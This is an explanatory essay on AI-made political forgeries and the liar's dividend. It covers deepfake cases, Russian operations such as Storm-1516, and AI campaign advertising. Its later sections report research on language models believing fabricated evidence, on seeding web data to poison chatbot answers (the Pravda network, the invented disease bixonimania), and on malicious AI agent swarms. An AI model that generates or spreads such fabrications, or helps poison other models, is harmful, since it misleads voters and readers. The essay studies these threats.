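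The researchers expected claims of fakery to work by making people doubt the story. Only their last experiment, which asked more directly whether the politician had really made the remark, found this effect. In that experiment, 44% of participants believed the story when the politician stayed silent, compared with 35% or 36% after a claim of fakery. Some participants may simply have liked a politician who fought back.

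Claiming that the story was fake also did better than apologizing, by 0.10 standard deviations. But its advantage over a plain denial that did not mention misinformation was only 0.06, too small to distinguish from chance. This weakens the case that deepfakes have created a new excuse. Politicians could always say "I never said that", and on this evidence, adding that the story is fake may gain them little. However, Schiff and colleagues note that public knowledge of misinformation may have made plain denials more believable too.

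### Why video was harder to deny

The most likely explanation for the difference between text and video is that people thought video was harder to fake. Viewers also see and hear the politician, while readers have to trust whoever wrote the story. The experiment may have exaggerated this difference, because the researchers removed the names of news organisations from the material. A transcript with no source is weak evidence, so it is reasonable to believe it less after a denial.

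The wording also differed. In the text version, the politician only had to deny that the story was true. In the video version, the politician claimed it was a deepfake, so a viewer who accepted the denial had to believe that somebody had gone to the trouble of making one.

The protection that video offered may not have lasted. A rallying claim worked against video only in the later experiment, in November 2022. By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. But that experiment also took place just after national elections, when party loyalty may have been stronger, so the researchers could not tell which change mattered. Convincing AI video has since become cheap to make and familiar. If people resisted such claims because they thought video was hard to fake, the claims should work better now, but these experiments are too old to test that prediction.

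### Denials outside the laboratory

People who falsely deny genuine evidence can support their denial by pointing to actual fakes. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012. Even if he had, nobody could tell from that whether the other pictures were genuine.

Courts can test such claims better than a television audience can. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* describes two cases. A lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, said the prosecution's evidence was deepfaked. The jury, which also heard testimony from Reffitt's son, convicted Reffitt in 2022. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued that recordings of Elon Musk discussing self-driving cars might be deepfakes. In 2023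 the judge tentatively ordered Musk to say under oath whether he had made the remarks. This is a good test because a speaker who lies under oath risks prosecution for perjury.

A false claim of forgery can be useful even if no judge believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who says that someone cloned the voice in a video of an unlawful order. The claim may delay the case and force both sides to pay for experts, and the commander can repeat it to the public whatever the judges decide.

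During the war in Sudan, people have dismissed genuine evidence as AI-generated both deliberately and by mistake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes a tweet that falsely alleged a deepfake to protect a politician's reputation. It contrasts this with the rumour that the paramilitary leader Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, was dead. Supporters of the army spread the rumour, but some people also wanted to believe it and mistook genuine footage of him for AI. From December 2023 he met several African leaders in person, which was much harder to dismiss than another video.

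### Useful doubt and general distrust

Some extra doubt is reasonable when fakes are common. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a problem in probability. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fake recordings and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If 100 of 1,000 recordings are fake, 20 fakes and 855 genuine recordings pass the check, so about 2% of those that pass are fake. If 500 are fake, 100 fakes and 475 genuine recordings pass, so the share rises to about 17%. A careful viewer should then be more doubtful of any recording that passes, which benefits a politician caught in a genuine one.

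So the objection that doubt is a healthy response to unreliable media is partly right. But in this example, a detector that caught 98% of the fakes would bring the figure back to about 2% without anyone having to become more suspicious. The calculation also treats all recordings alike. A viewer who knows who filmed an event, or has seen footage of it from a second camera, has much less reason to worry about the general share of fakes.

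Better judgement and general distrust can look the same if researchers ask only about fakes. Someone might believe 90 of 100 genuine recordings and 60 of 100 fakes before a media literacy course, and only 30 of the fakes afterwards. If the person still believes 90 of the genuine recordings, the course has taught them to tell genuine recordings from fakes. If that number falls to 60, the person has only become more suspicious of everything, and a guilty politician can deny a genuine recording more easily. The general warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment seems to have made people more suspicious in this way.

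Schiff and colleagues found no evidence that a single false claim lowered trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was already low, at 23% to 33% among people who saw no such claim, and the experiments could not show how years of repeated false claims might affect it.

An accusation of forgery is most useful when it identifies a fault that other people can check, as Zinoviev's did in 1924. Anyone could have used Dastis's remark about old photos against any picture from Catalonia, including the genuine ones.

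## What have AI-made fabrications achieved so far?

There are thousands of AI fakes, in addition to the genuine recordings that politicians dismiss as AI. Counting the fakes is fairly easy. It is harder to find out how many people they reached, harder still to learn whether they changed anyone's beliefs, and hardest to show that they changed anyone's vote or decision.

News reports usually give a fake video's view count, which can be far larger than the number of votes it changes. Suppose a fake video of a candidate gets a million views. If each viewer watched it two or three times, it reached about 400,000 people. Perhaps 100,000 of them can vote in the election, 5,000 come to think worse of the candidate, and 500 change their vote.

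### The Slovak recording

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording spread on Facebook and Telegram. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-Western party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to be discussing with the journalist Monika Tódová how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said the recording was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. But Slovakia bans campaigning in the 48 hours before a vote, which made it harder to reply. Šimečka's party came second to Smer, whose leader, Robert Fico, had promised to stop military aid to Ukraine.

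Exit polls wrongly put Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead, but their error is not evidence that a deepfake decided the election. Some commentators abroad concluded that it had, citing those polls and the recording's timing. But exit polls ask people how they have already voted, so they should have reflected any loss of voters the recording caused. Polls from before the recording disagreed about who was leading, and several had Smer in front.

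Smer won 22.9% of the vote and Progressive Slovakia 18.0%, a gap of nearly 148,000 votes. The recording would have kept Šimečka from first place only if it had made about one in eight of his supporters switch to Smer in two days, or more than one in five stay at home or choose other parties. Even if he had come first, he might not have become prime minister, because Fico's three-party coalition held 79 of the 150 seats.

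Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in 2024 that talk of the deepfake distracted from better explanations for the election result. Many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions or sympathised with Russia, and some politicians had been spreading false claims for years. The recording may still have changed some votes, but nobody has measured how many.

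### The baseline from 2024

Before the 2024 American election, experts warned about deepfakes of candidates and sixteen states passed laws on AI in campaigns, according to PolitiFact. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, then examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world that the magazine *WIRED* had collected. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Venezuelan journalists, for example, had used AI presenters to protect themselves from their government. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that the makers of the deceptive ones could usually have produced similar material cheaply without AI, by editing a video or hiring an impersonator. They concluded that demand for misinformation mattered more than the tools for producing it.

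Their study counted only the items *WIRED* had found and did not measure their effects. Britain's Alan Turing Institute identified 16 viral AI fakes in the country's general election and 11 in the European and French elections. According to VICE, it found almost no evidence that they had affected the results.

Calls imitating President Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire to save their votes for November instead of voting in the primary. Investigators estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 people received the calls, but no one knows how many stayed home because of them. Biden won the primary easily, although his name was not on the ballot and supporters had to write it in.

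### Storm-1516

The best-documented producer of fakes is a Russian operation that Microsoft named Storm-1516. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, studied 77 of its campaigns from August 2023 to 5 March 2025. The campaigns seem mainly intended to discredit Ukraine's government so that Western countries stop helping it. The operators also attack European and American politicians, especially around elections. They use deepfakes, forged documents and amateur actors who pose as witnesses.

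Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, who first described the operation, call its method "narrative laundering". Someone introduces a story through an obscure source, passes it through several outlets to hide its origin, and then gets it to an outlet with real readers. In one early case, a woman in a video said that Cartier had fired her from its New York shop after she served Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. She showed a receipt, dated 22 September 2023, for more than a million dollars' worth of jewellery, but Zelenska was in Canada that day. According to Clemson's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’*, the Nigerian news site *The Nation* carried the story in early October, as did other African sites.

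The KGB had promoted its AIDS story in much the same way, through newspapers in developing countries. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) describes the new campaign as a return to the past with modern technology, which makes it faster, larger and cheaper. Unlike some earlier Russian campaigns, it does not depend mainly on fake social media personas. Alliance4Europe, which studied the operation in Moldova, found real pro-Russian influencers, sites full of AI-generated articles, and fan accounts for celebrities such as Ivanka Trump that passed the stories to millions of followers, whereas Secondary Infektion's throwaway accounts had none.

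Many of Storm-1516's best-known fakes did not need AI. In September 2024 Microsoft attributed to the operation a video in which an actress claimed that Kamala Harris, then running for president, had left her paralysed in a hit-and-run accident in 2011. The operators published it on the website of a San Francisco television station that did not exist. Another forgery was a letter in which President Volodymyr Zelensky's office seemed to demand a plan to damage Donald Trump's image. Kyiv Post reports that the seal and signature had been digitally altered and that the layout did not match the office's real letters. The forger could have done this with ordinary editing software.

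AI has since become more important to the operation. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* reports that Microsoft recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated videos for the network in the first three months of 2026. This figure cannot be compared directly with VIGINUM's 77 campaigns, because one campaign can include many videos. Euromaidan Press describes a related Russian tactic in Ukraine, using AI-generated characters who appear to belong to groups that people trust. Forgers can now invent a respected source, such as a soldier or doctor, although a reporter who checks will find no colleagues or past for that person.

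### How the yacht story reached Congress

In November 2023 an obscure YouTube channel showed documents that seemed to prove associates of Zelensky had bought two yachts for $75 million. The implication was that they had paid with American aid. DCWeekly, a website that posed as a Washington newspaper, turned this into a news story. The yachts were real, but both were still for sale when the BBC checked in December.

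The claim reached American politicians within days. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman, shared it on X. J. D. Vance, then a senator, said in a podcast interview that some people would cut pensions so that one of Zelensky's ministers could buy a bigger yacht. After Zelensky met senators in December, the Republican Thom Tillis told CNN that colleagues had worried about aid money being spent on yachts and that Zelensky had denied it.

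Tillis's account is unusually good evidence of influence because he supported the aid and attended the meeting. It shows that the story took up time in a discussion about whether to fund a war, but not that it changed a vote. Greene and Vance had opposed the aid long before the yacht story appeared, and Republican leaders were delaying the aid mainly to get stricter border controls. Congress approved about $61 billion for Ukraine in April 2024. The story may have made the delay easier to defend to voters, but the delay would probably have happened without it.

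Similar stories kept appearing after this one was proved false. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, lists later stories claiming that the Zelenskys had bought more yachts, a ranch in Wyoming, a stolen Cézanne and properties that had belonged to Bill Cosby and the rapper Diddy. EDMO suggests that the operators may continue because the stories have some impact. They may also continue because they are paid by the story, as researchers suspected with Secondary Infektion.

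Maitland and Lee (2025), analysts at NewsGuard, write that the operation's claims often get millions of views. Some of those views come from fake accounts. Moldova is a useful test because the operation tried to discredit the governing party before the September 2025 election. The party won about half the vote and kept its majority. It might have done better without the campaign, but the campaign did not achieve its main purpose.

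### What AI did for one propaganda site

The operators of DCWeekly began using AI in September 2023, and some of the site's articles still contained traces of their instructions to the language model. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site before and after the change to measure what AI had done for a real campaign. They examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that output had roughly doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The site also covered a wider range of subjects.

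The researchers then asked people to read articles from before and after the operators began using AI. Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, reports that readers found the later articles about as credible and persuasive as the earlier ones. So AI helped the operators produce more articles, but there is no sign that the articles became more convincing.

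This is the best evidence available on output, but a comparison over time cannot fully separate the effect of AI from that of other changes at the site, such as extra money or staff. Most of the articles were rewritten news that made DCWeekly look like a real newspaper, so the experiment is better evidence of the quality of this cover than of the forged stories it was meant to support.

Publishing twice as many articles also doesn't necessarily bring twice as many readers. If a site goes from 20 articles a day with 500 readers each to 40 articles with 250 readers each, its total readership stays at 10,000. The extra articles could still help a forger, because a site with hundreds of ordinary stories looks less suspicious to someone who arrives through a false one.

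### What AI companies see

Companies that sell AI models can sometimes see how a campaign works because its operators type their requests into the product. In May 2024 OpenAI described five influence operations whose accounts it had closed. The operators had used its models to write and translate comments and articles, correct their grammar and debug code. OpenAI rated the operations' impact on a scale devised by Ben Nimmo, who had led the study of Secondary Infektion. None of the five scored above two on the scale, which runs from one, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to six, for an operation that prompts a policy response or a call for violence.

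In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service whose operators ran more than 100 fake political accounts for several clients. They used Anthropic's Claude models to write comments and to choose when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but nothing they posted went viral. The operators seem to have wanted long, unremarkable relationships with their audience, so virality is a poor measure of their success.

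Other researchers have reported similarly modest results. In 2025, Graphika examined nine propaganda operations, some linked to the Chinese and Russian governments. All had adopted AI for images, video, text or translation, but they often used it badly, according to NBC News in *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025).

An Iranian operation that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 did better. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the operators used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write news stories in their names. They tried to place almost 100 stories with small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and some real outlets published them. In the terms of the older cases, these outlets were intermediaries that readers already trusted. A small paper with few staff is an easy target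 for a free, well-written article, but asking to speak to the reporter by phone might have stopped many of these. It is not known how many people read or believed the stories.

AI companies see only the people who use their own products, and they have an interest in reporting operations that they stopped early, because such reports reflect well on them. Their reports do not cover operators who run freely available models on their own computers, and those operators may be more careful.

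### A forgery charge in New York

Most of these operators are abroad and out of reach of the police. An exception is Jonathan Rinaldi, a Republican who ran for New York City Council in 2025. In June 2026, prosecutors in Queens charged him with three counts of forgery and 15 counts of possessing a forged instrument. The Queens District Attorney alleges that he regularly made and posted AI images between January 2025 and election day in November, and says he faces up to two years in prison.

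The posts included news articles that seemed to come from real outlets and reported endorsements Rinaldi had never received, including one from former governor Andrew Cuomo. Queens Eagle's *Queens candidate arrested over deceptive use of AI on campaign trail* reports that Rinaldi first claimed someone had hacked his account. He now defends the posts as free speech, according to the Associated Press' *New York City Council Candidate Is Accused of Forgery Over AI-Generated Posts*.

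The alleged forgeries were about as easy to check as the Howard letters in Australia. The *Eagle* was one of the papers Rinaldi imitated, and its editors knew what they had published. It reported the fakes during the campaign, and he lost. Voters may have ignored the posts or never seen them, and a Republican had poor chances in that district anyway, so his loss is weak evidence of how persuasive the posts were. The case may matter more for its legal outcome. Prosecutors do not have to show that a forgery changed any votes, but AI election cases can still fail in court. In 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Steve Kramer, the consultant who had commissioned the Biden calls, although a federal regulator had fined him $6 million.

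### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The biggest change since 2024 is in paid advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI by 4 September 2026. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reported more than 200 by late October. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put total spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and reported that 90% of the ads came from groups on the Republican side. The project estimated that only $50,000 was spent in 2024, so almost any serious use of AI would have produced a very large multiple.

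These figures do not measure forgery, because an advertisement "enhanced" with AI may be an obvious cartoon or have a computer-generated background. American campaigns also have to say who paid for a broadcast advertisement, while most forgers hide their identity. But some of the advertisements did invent footage of real people. In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a video in which an AI copy of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, says that every day of the government shutdown gets better for his party. Schumer had said this to a news site, though not on camera, which made it harder for him to complain about the fake recording without repeating his words.

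In Texas, a conservative group used AI in advertisements attacking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) found that the advertisements distorted his words and positions. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI.

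The spending does show that campaigns bought a large audience. In early September, spending averaged almost $490,000 per advertisement. Nearly all of that must have gone on air time and online placement, since generating a short video costs very little. A campaign with money can put its video in front of voters whether or not they want to see it, whereas AI fakes on social media depend on strangers to share them.

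It is less clear whether the advertisements persuaded anyone. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University study in which viewers rated deepfakes at least as credible as real videos. That suggests a campaign loses little by using a fake, at least among viewers who do not know it is fake. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* argues that such videos mainly excite online supporters, who may then donate or share the videos, and do less for a candidate's standing with ordinary voters, but it acknowledges that this is speculation.

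Many makers of AI propaganda do not try to deceive anyone. *Generative Propaganda*, an interview study from Taiwan and India that shares its main title with the work on DCWeekly, found that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. The study also reports that the word "deepfake" had led fact-checkers and officials to expect more deception than they encountered.

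The Texas advertisements changed how Talarico, their target, campaigned. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, describes a Talarico advertisement in which he walks among television sets showing the attacks and denies, among other things, that he belongs to the Chinese Communist Party. Another of his advertisements carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI." He was spending his own money to answer claims his opponents had chosen, although he evidently thought he could turn the fakes against them.

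Early assessments after the 2026 US election contain little about its outcome. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports on a meeting of researchers days before the election, where much of the discussion was about election officials and about chatbots as a source of information. Only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election, so any false claims that chatbots passed on could have directly reached only a limited part of the electorate.

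### Which effects have been shown

| Case | Items produced | People reached | Beliefs changed | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak recording | One recording | Many, but no reliable count | Not measured | Assumed by some; the margin makes it unlikely |
| New Hampshire calls | One message | 5,000 to 25,000 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Yacht story | Forged documents and articles | Included members of Congress | Some senators were worried | Delay in aid had other causes |
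| DCWeekly after adopting AI | About twice as many articles | Not established | As persuasive as before, in an experiment | Not measured |
| Storm-1516 in 2026 | Over 1,000 AI videos in three months | Millions of views for some posts | Not measured | Not established |
| Iranian news stories | Almost 100 | Readers of some real outlets | Not measured | Some editors published them |
| Midterm advertisements | More than 200 | Large paid audiences | Not measured in the field | Talarico changed his advertising; votes unknown |

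The evidence for the first two measures has become much stronger since 2024. Operators produce more fabrications, campaigns pay to distribute them, and some have reached legislators and real newsrooms. The laboratory experiments show that deepfakes can change what people believe about a stranger in an invented story. It is still an assumption that AI-made fabrications have changed many people's beliefs about real politicians or decided an election.

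But, as with the Zinoviev letter, an effect big enough to decide a close race could go unnoticed. In an evenly divided electorate, an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a fake moved one voter in a hundred. An ordinary opinion poll has about 1,000 respondents.

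## Which limits on forgers does AI remove, and which remain?

AI has made forgeries much cheaper to produce, but production was only one of a forger's difficulties. For each of the six stages of a campaign, the table shows what AI can supply and what a forger still has to find elsewhere.

| Stage | What used to be scarce | What AI makes cheap | What stays scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the item | Skill, languages, time | Fluent text, voices, images | Facts that only the victim or an archive knows |
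| Giving it a false origin | Accomplices, supporting material | Invented witnesses, websites and related documents | Real people and records that confirm the story |
| Getting an intermediary | Access and trust | Many approaches at once | The trust of a respected outlet or official |
| Influencing a decision | Good timing | Speed | A decision-maker who is willing to act on it |
| Surviving exposure | Time before the proof appears | Replacements for exposed items | Any control over what others can prove |
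| Lasting influence | Printers and translators | New versions in any language | People who want to repeat the claim |

### Cheaper forgers

Soviet specialists usually spent months on a major forgery, but the imitation of President Biden's voice reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that some systems can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. It also cites a study in which people correctly identified AI-generated images only 62% of the time, not much better than guessing.

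Forgers no longer need to know the language they forge in well. Misspelled names and foreign grammar gave away several Soviet and Russian forgeries, and language models rarely make such mistakes.

Meier (2025) points out in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* that propagandists who wanted a false photograph used to need a photographer, equipment and a staged scene. Otherwise they had to reuse an old picture, and anyone who found the original could prove the deception, which is how Philip Graves exposed the *Protocols*. A newly generated image or text may have no original to find.

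AI helps less with facts that the forger cannot look up. The Niger forgers could have used a language model to find out who was foreign minister in October 2000, but whoever forged the Howard letters could not have used one to find out what John Howard and Jeff Kennett had really written to each other.

With AI, fewer people need to know about a forgery. A forger who runs a model on their own computer doesn't need a typist or translator who might later talk, and no AI company has a record of the requests. Historians learned much of what they know about older forgeries from confessions and defectors, so future cases may be harder to solve.

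These savings matter most to forgers without an intelligence service behind them. A political consultant or a small group of activists can now attempt forgeries they could not have made before. The KGB already had specialists and time, and found it harder to get anyone important to take a story seriously.

### Fabrications that support one another

People who see a single forged memo may ask why nothing else mentions its contents. *On the Horizon* (Horvitz, 2022) describes forgers who prepare for that question by fitting a set of fabricated items around real events to create a "synthetic history". Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, calls these sets "compositional deepfakes". In his basic example, the forger makes two false recordings and dates them between two real events to suggest how one led to the other. A staged event later completes the story. The forger watches how people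 react and adds or changes items.

Horvitz worries that a story mixing real and invented events could explain what happened more persuasively than the truth does. That is plausible, because true accounts usually have loose ends and a forger can design a story without any. Horvitz also imagines software that would search for the most convincing mix.

Before AI, the forged papers and pressured witnesses at Katyn supported one another, as did Kujau's Hitler Diaries and the forged samples that examiners compared them with. The Katyn operation required a secret police force and control of the territory. AI could now produce the papers and some video testimony with few resources, but not a witness who can meet foreign journalists in person.

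Horvitz also discusses fabrications planted in advance. In November 2021 a Russian television series on YouTube falsely linked American-funded laboratories in Ukraine to biological weapons. Few people noticed. When Russia invaded in February 2022, ten news sites under Russian control or influence cited the claim as a known finding from the year before. The KGB had used the *Patriot* letter in the same way in 1985.

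A publication date is hard to fake when an independent site or library has recorded it, so a forger who wants a claim to look prophetic has to publish it and wait for events to fit. But AI makes it easy to publish many different claims and later promote whichever one turns out to match. People who see only that one may find it as prophetic as readers in 1920 found the *Protocols*.

Horvitz wrote his paper before the release of ChatGPT, and most of it is a forecast. Storm-1516 has combined forged documents, actors and false news sites in a simple version of what he described, but nobody has documented a long synthetic history that AI planned.

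### How much three documents should count for

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe, or odds of 1 to 9. Then a bank statement, an email and a recording appear, each five times as likely to turn up if the minister is guilty as if not. If the three are independent, each multiplies the odds by five, raising them to 125 to 9, or a probability of about 93%.

If all three came from one source, they count only once, which raises the odds to 5 to 9 and the probability to about 36%. A forger who supplies mutually supporting documents is trying to have each one counted separately, when together they deserve to count at most once.

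The Niger papers had this effect without AI. The first two foreign reports of the uranium deal both derived from them, so any official who took the second report as confirmation of the first was counting one forgery twice.

When documents are easy to fake, genuine ones also become weaker evidence, which helps the guilty. People may reasonably judge each document only 1.5 times likelier to appear if the minister is guilty than if the minister is innocent. Three independent documents would then raise the probability of guilt from 10% to 27%.

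A larger set of forgeries is more likely to contain a mistake that investigators can prove. Suppose each document has a 5% chance of containing one. A single document will probably escape exposure, but a set of 68, the number in the Sisson collection, has a 97% chance of containing at least one provable mistake. AI can help a forger check that the documents agree with one another and with public records, but not with a private diary or a closed archive. A long synthetic history is therefore safest from exposure where few outsiders have records of their own.

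### Crowds with one author

The same problem arises when the apparent confirmation comes from people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents work toward a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

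AI agents could keep thousands of characters active for years, each with its own style and interests, which earlier operations could not do. Secondary Infektion's operators usually abandoned an account after one post. Russia's Internet Research Agency employed people to run false accounts during the 2016 American election, but Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of its Twitter operation in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

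Schroeder and colleagues are most concerned about false consensus. People often judge a claim partly by how many others seem to accept it, which is sensible when those others have judged it independently. If one operator controls 1,000 accounts, their agreement is no stronger evidence than that operator's word. A swarm could support a forged document with accounts posing as local witnesses, experts and worried citizens, all dependent on one source, like the three documents about the minister.

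A swarm of AI accounts can imitate a crowd better than it can imitate an institution. Readers trusted the Zinoviev letter because the Foreign Office had protested about it, and journalists could telephone Jakob Segal, a real professor. No university will confirm an invented professor's appointment. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if AI posts fill social media, people may rely more on established outlets and famous names. A respected intermediary would then be even more valuable to a forger, but no easier to get.

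They present these harms as conditional. The commercial service that Anthropic described in 2025 met only part of their definition.

### Two thousand attempts

If each attempt costs almost nothing, a forger can keep trying after many failures. Suppose each forgery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting picked up by a serious news outlet. Ten attempts give about a 1% chance of at least one success, and 2,000 attempts give about 86%.

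This assumes that each attempt has the same chance regardless of the others, but after a few fakes from unknown senders, editors check the next one more carefully and warn colleagues. If the chance falls to 1 in 100,000 after the first 100 attempts, the other 1,900 add little, and the overall chance of a success is only about 11%. Sending 2,000 versions of one story to the same newsroom is also closer to one attempt than to 2,000.

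Secondary Infektion is a rough test. Its operators posted at least 2,500 items. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, they would have had a 92% chance of at least one success. Their only large success involved apparently genuine papers, so the real chance for each forgery was probably much lower than 1 in 1,000, though a single figure may not make sense.

One attempt can also improve the chances of others. When one outlet publishes a forgery, others may cite it, and Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work. The Iranian operators of 2026 placed some of their almost 100 stories, a far higher rate than 1 in 1,000. Warnings protect only the editors who hear them, so an operator with 2,000 attempts may do best by finding outlets that haven't been warned.

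### AI systems as intermediaries

Many people now ask a chatbot about things they might once have looked up in a newspaper. A forger whose claim gets into a popular chatbot's answers reaches its users without convincing an editor.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested how seven language models respond to fabricated evidence. They had a model write false claims based on real news articles, along with polished support such as invented expert statements and supposed leaks. The seven models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. They were hard to fool without the evidence, but adding it raised their belief scores by 93% on average. GPT-5's average score for the subtlest false claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91, moving from disbelief to belief. In 29% of cases, cautious advice such as waiting for confirmation gave way to riskier advice, such as acting immediately.

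Human experts also found 89.5% of the evidence credible, so these results do not show that the models were unusually easy to fool. Convincing documents should make anyone somewhat more confident in a claim. But here the claim and all its support came from one source, so the documents deserved less weight than their number suggested. OpenAI has released several newer models since GPT-5, and they may do better.

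An official format helps false information deceive AI models, as it does people. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave 20 models about 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports that the models accepted the false information about 32% of the time overall, and almost 47% of the time when it appeared in a realistic hospital discharge summary.

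In those experiments, the researchers gave the false material directly to the model. Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg instead put information about an invented disease, bixonimania, where AI systems could find it. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she traces the idea to her lectures to students on where language models get their data. Chatbots began to describe the disease as real, although Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* suggests the information was obviously wrong. Nobody else had written about bixonimania, so a model that searched for it would have found only her material.

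Russian propagandists may be trying something similar on a large scale. The Pravda network's roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed aimed more at chatbots than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard then reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

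*LLMs grooming or data voids?* found much less. In April 2025 its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions repeatedly and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions and not publishing all of them. In their own test, too, nearly all the citations came from very specific questions that no reliable source had covered. They conclude that these gaps, which they call "data voids", explain most of the false answers, rather than successful manipulation.

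That distinction is less reassuring for forgery, because a new forgery nearly always starts in a data void. No reliable source has written about an event that never happened, so the forger who invents it is also the first to write about it. Lawfare describes how this can work with Storm-1516, whose stories appear on so many sites that they get into the search results AI systems summarise.

Chatbots do much better with well-known falsehoods. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested misleading claims about American elections and found that no model affirmed them more than 4% of the time, though two gave vague or hedged answers to about a fifth of them. A chatbot may therefore be a good defence against an old forgery such as the *Protocols*, since it can tell a reader about Joly's satire straight away, but it is likely to be a weaker defence against a document that has just appeared.

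Answers from several chatbots can be less independent than answers from several experts. In the study of data voids, different chatbots supported false claims when asked the same questions, presumably because they had found the same pages. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, chatbots also tend to cite copies of articles instead of the originals. A user may then see three answers with three different links and not realise that they all come from one source.

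### Is demand the real limit?

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that supply has never limited the reach of false material. A fake has no effect until somebody sees it, and people's attention is finite. Most people get their news from a few sources they trust, while those who consume a lot of misinformation usually go looking for it and can already find more than they want. On this view, doubling the supply mostly produces more items that nobody reads.

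Even people who see political messages seldom change their minds. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how Americans voted in general elections. In another experiment, showing about 1.7 million voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months had minimal effect.

They also doubt that better fakes would help much. A poor phone video shared by the BBC has more impact than a perfect one shared by a stranger, because people expect the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve a stranger's video, but it does little to improve the stranger's reputation.

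The history of forgery supports much of this. Secondary Infektion produced many forgeries but reached almost no audience, and the forgeries that spread matched a suspicion people already had. But demand does not explain everything. The suspicion behind the AIDS story already existed in 1983, when the *Patriot* letter failed to spread, and the growing epidemic was only one of the things that had changed by 1986.

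In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made an earlier version of the argument, relying mainly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media. They accept that AI might do more harm elsewhere. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) have since extended the concern about swarms to Africa, where the KGB's AIDS story had many of its readers.

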